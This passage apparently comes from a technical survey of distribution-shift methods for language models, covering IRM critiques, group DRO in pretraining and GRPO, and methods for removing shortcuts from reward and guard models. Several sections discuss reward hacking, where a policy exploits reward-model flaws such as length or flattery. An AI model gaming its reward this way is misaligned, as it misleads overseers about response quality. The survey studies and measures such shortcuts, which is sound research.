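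Tian and colleagues explain this by treating each type of error as an environment. Wrong solutions often contain valid steps, and in their view a model trained on many types of error would learn the reasoning common to them. They argue that sharing one vocabulary head across all environments encourages such features. But ordinary training also uses one shared head, and their training does not enforce IRM's constraint that this head be optimal in each environment separately. The variety of errors is also limited, since 71% of the wrong mathematical solutions fall into a single category. Their other explanation, that wrong solutions slow down overfitting, does not require invariance and fits the training curves they report. The method they derive from these results gives more weight to examples whose loss has recently fallen little, and it does not use the error types.

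Su and colleagues also present their editing method as a form of IRM. Their reformulated objective minimises the highest risk over a set of environment-dependent classifiers, which is closer to group DRO than to IRM's requirement that one head be optimal in every environment. They add a total-variation penalty related to the one in IRMv1.

### Principle and engineering

The obstacles differ in what it would take to remove them:

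| Obstacle | Basis | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No single feature vector | Derivation | A domain classifier that reads whole sequences of hidden states |
| Number of dimensions | Arithmetic | Averaging over batches, a kernel distance or a domain classifier |
| Conflict with prediction | Derivation, with a published counterpart for classifiers | Domains that call for the same next tokens |
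| Text reveals its source | Published for coloured digits, derivation for text | Contexts that occur in several domains |
| Scalar head | Published for classifiers, derivation for language models | Full heads, or a calibration penalty in each environment |
| Reference and generated text differ | Derivation | Penalties on generated text, with a way to score it |

More computing power or a better optimiser would not resolve the conflict with prediction or the problem that sources are easy to recognise. The first follows from requiring equal feature distributions, and the second from the definition of IRM. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from recognising a source also stops it from writing in that source's style. If the condition instead lets the model recognise the source, it may not constrain the model at all.

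The other four are engineering problems, though solving one can reveal a fundamental one. For example, a domain classifier that reads every position would align the representations properly, but the alignment would then have its full negative effect on the model's predictions.

Neither problem of principle arises when the correct output does not depend on the domain and the trainer can show the model the same content in several forms. Su and colleagues' rephrased questions come close to meeting these conditions. Cheng and colleagues' problems meet them only partly, because the logic is the same across the four subjects but a medical solution still needs medical words.

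## What is used with language models instead

Most work on distribution shift in language models does not constrain the hidden states of the model that generates text. Some methods reweight the training losses, which requires no access to the model's internals. Others constrain features, but in models that output a single score rather than text. A third approach aims to get the same answer when the same content is worded differently.

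### Reweighting sources of text

Group DRO applies directly to language models, with topics or sources of text as the groups. But some text is harder to predict than other text, however good the model is. Suppose a model's loss is 1.8 nats per token on computer code and 3.6 on forum chat, while the lowest possible losses are 1.0 and 3.5. Group DRO then puts its weight on chat, where the model can improve by only 0.1, and gives code little weight unless the loss on code rises to match. Subtracting the lowest possible loss leaves 0.8 for code and 0.1 for chat, which moves the weight to code. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so people training models subtract the loss of a reference model instead.

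Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) used this correction in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. Their reference model predicted each word from the one before it. They grouped text by topic and trained for the worst mixture of topics, with a limit on how much any topic's share could grow. If the limit is a factor of five, a topic that makes up 5% of the training text can count for at most 25%. When trained on a mixture of news and Yelp reviews, their model had a perplexity 5.5 points lower on reviews alone than an ordinary model did.

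*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses group DRO only to choose the proportions of the training data:

1. Train a small reference model on the original mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, where the loss for each source is the amount by which this model's loss exceeds the reference model's.
3. Average the group weights over the course of training. These averages are the new proportions.
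4. Train the large model on the new mixture in the ordinary way.

The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one 8 billion. On the Pile, the new mixture raised the large model's average accuracy on downstream tasks by 6.5 points, and the model needed about 38% of the training steps to reach the accuracy obtained with the original mixture. Perplexity improved on every source, including those whose share had fallen. However, the large model is trained to minimise an average loss, so it has no worst-case guarantee.

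Subtracting a reference model's loss can hide room for improvement if the reference model is weak. Suppose a loss of 2.0 is possible on a rare language, but the reference model only reaches 3.0. A second model that also reaches 3.0 has no excess loss, so the language gets little weight even though the loss could fall by 1.0.

### Group DRO in reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn partly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, the model writes several solutions to a problem and a program marks each as right (+1) or wrong (−1). Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If one of four solutions is right, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong solution's is −0.58. Training makes solutions with positive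 advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds group DRO to this procedure. It sorts problems into ten levels of difficulty by how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem has recently succeeded. Problems move between groups as the model improves, but only after crossing a boundary by a set margin, so that chance results do not move them back and forth.

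The first of two methods, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a running score S for each group. With ℓ as the group's average loss in the current batch, the update is

S ← 0.88 S + 0.12 ℓ.

The method then multiplies the advantages in that group by exp(0.65 S), capped at 15. This resembles the usual group DRO algorithm, except that older losses gradually count for less.

The other method, Rollout-GDRO, doesn't change the advantages. It varies the number of solutions per problem, with the average fixed at four. If the gradient from one solution has variance v, averaging over n solutions reduces it to about v/n. The average variance is lowest when n is proportional to √v. For example, if v is 1 for half of the problems and 9 for the rest, the best allocation is two solutions for each problem in the first half and six for each in the second. The average variance is then 1.0, compared with 1.25 if every problem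 gets four solutions.

Panaganti and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts was right on the test benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains of 5 to 7 points are large, but they come from comparing the best checkpoint of each run, which favours methods whose results fluctuate more. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% with GRPO to 37.7% with ordinary group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. Panaganti and colleagues did not design the experiments to measure performance under distribution shift and leave that to future work.

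GRPO avoids training on impossible problems. If all four solutions to a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero, so giving the problem a large weight has no effect. In this respect, subtracting the average reward has the same effect as subtracting a reference loss.

But the same subtraction makes the loss, as the paper defines it, a poor measure of difficulty. The advantages for each problem add up to zero, so the average loss on solutions drawn from the current model is also zero however many are correct, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. It is therefore unclear why the weights shifted, as the paper reports, towards problems that the model solves in 60% to 90% of its sets of eight attempts. One possible reason is that the implementation divides each group's loss by its share of the batch, which favours rare groups.

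### Aligning the features of a reward model

Feature constraints are easier to apply to a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)),

and training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The head reads one feature vector of fixed length. A good answer can get the same score in English and Korean, so aligning the two languages need not remove anything the head needs. The problem of unequal class proportions also largely disappears if both domains consist of such pairs, because exactly half of the responses in each are preferred ones.

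A language model trained to maximise a reward model's score, called the policy, may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, for example by writing longer or more flattering answers. This is called reward hacking. Selecting the highest-scoring of several finished responses also exploits these flaws. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and length, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 responses raises both by 1.46 standard deviations on average. If the reward model gives length half as much weight, quality rises by 1.85 standard deviations and length by 0.93. Making a reward model less sensitive to a shortcut such as length therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

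*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adapts the idea behind DANN to this setting. Its method, DIAL, uses preference pairs from a source domain and unlabelled responses from a target domain. It adds two heads to Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. One is a linear reward head. The other is a small network called the critic, which estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' features. This is the smallest average distance that the features of one domain would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

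The Wasserstein distance also equals the largest difference between a function's average on the source domain and its average on the target domain, among functions whose slope never exceeds 1. Each training step therefore updates the critic to output higher numbers for source features than for target features, with a penalty that keeps its slope near 1. It then updates the language model to shrink this difference and to predict the source preferences. Once a domain classifier like DANN's separates the domains perfectly, it may provide almost no gradient, but the Wasserstein distance still falls whenever the source and target features move closer together.

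Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer. The first three rows give average accuracy on preference pairs, and the last gives Spearman's rank correlation with human grades:

| Transfer | Source labels only | Best other method without target labels | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 61.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Clean to noisy text | 67.1% | 65.3% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
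| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Essay fragments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The first row is close to an ideal case for alignment because the domains differed in language but hardly in content. The data came from three Reddit forums, and the versions in other languages were machine translations of the same collection. DIAL did as well as a model trained on preferences in the target language. For the second row, a language model rewrote the posts in formal English to create the clean source, and the original posts were the noisy target. Continuing to train the model to predict target text, a simpler way to use unlabelled data, did not improve on training with source labels alone in any of the first three rows.

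In the third row, source and target come from the same distribution, so the gain is not evidence of robustness to a shift. The unlabelled responses help by showing where the clusters lie, which ten examples are too few to reveal.

The last row is the hardest test. The source data are essay fragments of about 10 to 100 words, and the target data are whole essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL improved on the source-only model but had a slightly lower rank correlation than a baseline that also trains the model to reproduce the preferred source responses. That difference is within the variation between runs, and DIAL had the highest Pearson's correlation (0.577 against 0.567). All of these methods did much worse than a model trained with target labels. Whole essays have qualities that fragments lack, such as structure, and alignment cannot supply labels for them.

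### The test with a spurious reward

Wu and Choudhury also built a task with a deliberate shortcut. Each example lists four foods from one category and one from another, and the model has to pick the odd one out. If the source always contains four fruits, a reward model can succeed by learning "not a fruit", which is useless when the target contains four vegetables. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. Over all 20 ordered pairs of five categories, target accuracy averaged 31.8% with source labels alone and 55.9% with DIAL, which did better on every pair.

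Alignment can help here because the shortcut is detectable in unlabelled data. One in five of the possible answers in the source is not a fruit, compared with nearly all of them in the target. A feature that encodes only "not a fruit" therefore has very different distributions in the two domains, whereas "the odd one out" applies to one answer in five in both.

The trace disappears if the source has four fruits and one vegetable and the target has four vegetables and one fruit. The model could then match source fruits with target vegetables and keep the wrong rule, as Wu and Choudhury acknowledge. Their theorem does not account for this possibility, because it bounds the target error by the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, with no term for the joint error J. Such a bound cannot hold in general for the features that DIAL aligns, since Zhao and colleagues give an example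 of perfect alignment with a target error of 100%.

A final experiment tested DIAL while a policy was being trained. As a policy changes, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. After each of 20 rounds of training, DIAL adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses, using them as the unlabelled target data. The task was to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous ("How do I kill a Python process") and refuse harmful ones. Over three runs, policies trained with DIAL improved faster and performed better on held-out questions than those trained with a fixed reward model.

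As training succeeds, this use of alignment brings back the problem of unequal class proportions. Half of the responses in the source pairs are rejected, but a good policy may produce acceptable responses 90% of the time. DIAL gives the alignment penalty a weight of only 0.01, which may limit the damage.

### Separating quality from shortcuts

Several other methods are designed to remove shortcuts from reward models without using a target domain. They differ in how much the trainer must know about the shortcuts in advance.

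PRISM needs a measurement of each shortcut. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025), these measurements include length, variety of vocabulary and GPT-4o's ratings of flattery. The training loss penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each measurement in a batch. It also requires a slightly larger difference in score between two responses whose measurements are similar, since the shortcuts cannot explain why a person preferred one of them. The measurements also include helpfulness, which is odd because a reward model should reward it.

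On the benchmark RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, and its average accuracy was 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next best model. But on the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more impressive style, its accuracy was 46.9%, below both the 50% expected from guessing and another model's 53.0%. A reward can be uncorrelated with a few measured shortcuts and still depend on style in other ways.

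Ye and colleagues also used PRISM to label pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The resulting policies gave answers of moderate length and had higher win rates against GPT-4 than policies based on a standard reward model or on either of two earlier corrections.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) present CARD, which needs only a marker for the shortcut. They train an encoder to split a text's features into two parts and a decoder to reconstruct the text from both. One part must be statistically independent of the marker, and the reward model receives only that part. They prove that this can recover all the features independent of the marker if the distribution of the remaining features changes enough with the marker.

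The guarantee is limited because a useful feature may not be independent of the marker. In the two-bit example, the digit and the colour are both correlated with the label, so they agree more than half the time. Requiring features to be independent of the colour would therefore rule out the digit, but requiring this only among examples with the same label would keep it.

To test CARD, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" mostly to preferred responses in training and varied how often it accompanied them at test. The worst accuracy across the test sets was 63% for CARD and 47% for a standard reward model. When colour and size were the misleading topics in shoe reviews, the worst accuracies were 60% and 31%. They used BERT as the encoder, an older and much smaller model than those in the other experiments, and did not train a policy on the rewards.

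*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, which needs no information about the shortcuts. An encoder divides the features of each response into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part, and the reward head uses only the causal part. A second head is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while a gradient reversal layer, as in DANN, trains the encoder to prevent this. Other loss terms limit the information in each part and ensure that the two together can reconstruct the original features.

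It is not obvious why this should remove shortcuts. If people in the training data prefer long answers, length helps to predict their preferences, so the adversarial head pushes length out of the non-causal part and the reward loss pulls it into the causal part. Only the limit on information counteracts this, and that limit applies equally to every feature. Lin and colleagues' result about inferring environments raises the same doubt, since one cannot tell from preferences alone which of two predictive features will remain reliable.

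CausalRM nevertheless did better than the other methods in a direct test. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, and to 30% of each kind in the test data. Compared with training and testing without the phrase, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for CausalRM and 11.4 points for a standard reward model.

They also trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows accuracy on mathematics. Results before the slash are for the two benchmarks the training data came from, and results after it are for five others. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that change the reward model's features. InfoRM limits the information in those features, much as CausalRM does.

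| Reward model | Accuracy of the reward model | Accuracy of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 66.9% / 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.9% / 83.0% | 67.8% / 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% / 82.5% | 48.0% / 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% / 82.2% | 72.5% / 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% / 85.6% | 74.0% / 89.6% |

CausalRM produced the best policy, though its lead over GoalRM is small. InfoRM's accuracy was less than two points below the standard reward model's, but reinforcement learning with InfoRM made the policy far worse, and the policy's predicted reward diverged from its true accuracy. Tests on policies matter because accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not measure how a reward model will rate the unusual responses that a policy finds when it maximises the score.

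### Training on altered examples

Another option is to change the data. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced Crome, which relies on a second language model to name the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It adds two kinds of synthetic pairs to the human preferences:

- **Pairs that differ in one quality.** The second model rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse, and the better version counts as preferred.
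- **Ties.** Two answers appear together with an unrelated question. Both are now useless, so the reward model should give them equal scores, whatever their length or style.

If the difference between the two scores in a tie is d, the loss is −½[ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)], where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The loss is lowest when the scores are equal (d = 0). Developers don't have to list the shortcuts, because the answers in a tie differ in whatever ways real answers do. But a reward model could also learn to give tied answers equal scores by detecting that they are irrelevant, and still score longer answers higher among relevant ones. Experiments are needed to find out how far the effect of training on ties extends to relevant answers.

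Crome raised the accuracy of a nine-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% when Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the alterations. An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 82.5%. The gain was largest on safety, from 77.5% to 87.1%. Crome's lead over the earlier method fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when a weaker model generated the alterations, so about half of that lead depended on the stronger model. Crome was also more accurate than the earlier method on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording and irrelevant additions.

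Srivastava and colleagues used Crome to choose the best of N responses from a fixed model, and GPT-4 compared its choices with the standard reward model's. For N = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28% of the time and the standard model's 14% of the time. For N = 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. This is evidence that Crome withstands some selection pressure. They did not use its rewards to train a policy with reinforcement learning, which is a harder test because the policy can learn to produce responses that the fixed model would almost never write.

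### The same judgement for every wording

The Crome experiments included ties between an answer and its paraphrase. Paraphrases can also serve as the main training signal, particularly for guard models, which classify responses as safe or unsafe to show to a user. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of a guard model that assigned "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, but the second counts as unsafe because its score is below the threshold of 0.5.

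One method for training guard models requires no human labels. A language model writes paraphrases of each response and discards those that change the meaning. The guard model scores the rest, and training moves every score towards a single target computed from them. Like feature alignment, this has a trivial solution, since a guard that gives everything the same score is consistent. Using the average score as the target came close to that solution. The guards' classifications changed less often between paraphrases, but largely because the guards classified more responses as safe, and their accuracy fell.

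Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a more cautious target, which depends on how the paraphrases' safety scores are distributed. If most scores are low and a few are high, the target is the 25th percentile, which pulls the high scores down. It is the 75th percentile if most are high and a few are low, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetrical. Across six guard models, the average rate at which at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict fell by 45% to 81%. Accuracy on a separate benchmark with human labels rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five models and fell by 0.1 for the sixth.

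That average gives equal weight to responses the guard rated confidently safe, confidently unsafe and in between. Before training, paraphrases reversed fewer than 1% of the confidently safe ratings, so nearly all of the improvement came from the other two categories.

On unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the gains generalised less well than the paper claims. For the larger Llama Guard model, the reversal rate fell from 58% to 37% for responses it had confidently judged unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for those it had confidently judged safe. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the rate fell from 20% to 17% for the unsafe group and rose from 18.9% to 26.9% for the safe group. Training on ordinary paraphrases made these guards more likely to reject a response they considered safe when it was reworded in an unusual style.

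The guard's scores can also agree with each other and still be wrong, because the training target comes from those same scores. If the guard wrongly rates most versions of a harmful response as safe, training will teach it to rate the rest as safe too.

Lopez-Paz proposes asking a model the same question under varied prompts and keeping only what is invariant across its answers. The prompts take the place of environments, and the method needs no access to the model's features or training data. The proposal is a sketch, with no experiments to show how well it works or which prompts to vary.

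Its main weakness is that all the answers come from one model, so they can share the same errors. If a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and its errors under five different prompts are independent, the majority answer is right 84% of the time. But the model might instead give the same wrong answer to 20% of the questions under every prompt, because its training data consistently contained that error, and answer the rest correctly 87.5% of the time, with independent errors. Its accuracy under a single prompt would still be 70%, but the majority of five would be right only 79% of the time, and adding more prompts could not raise this above 80%.
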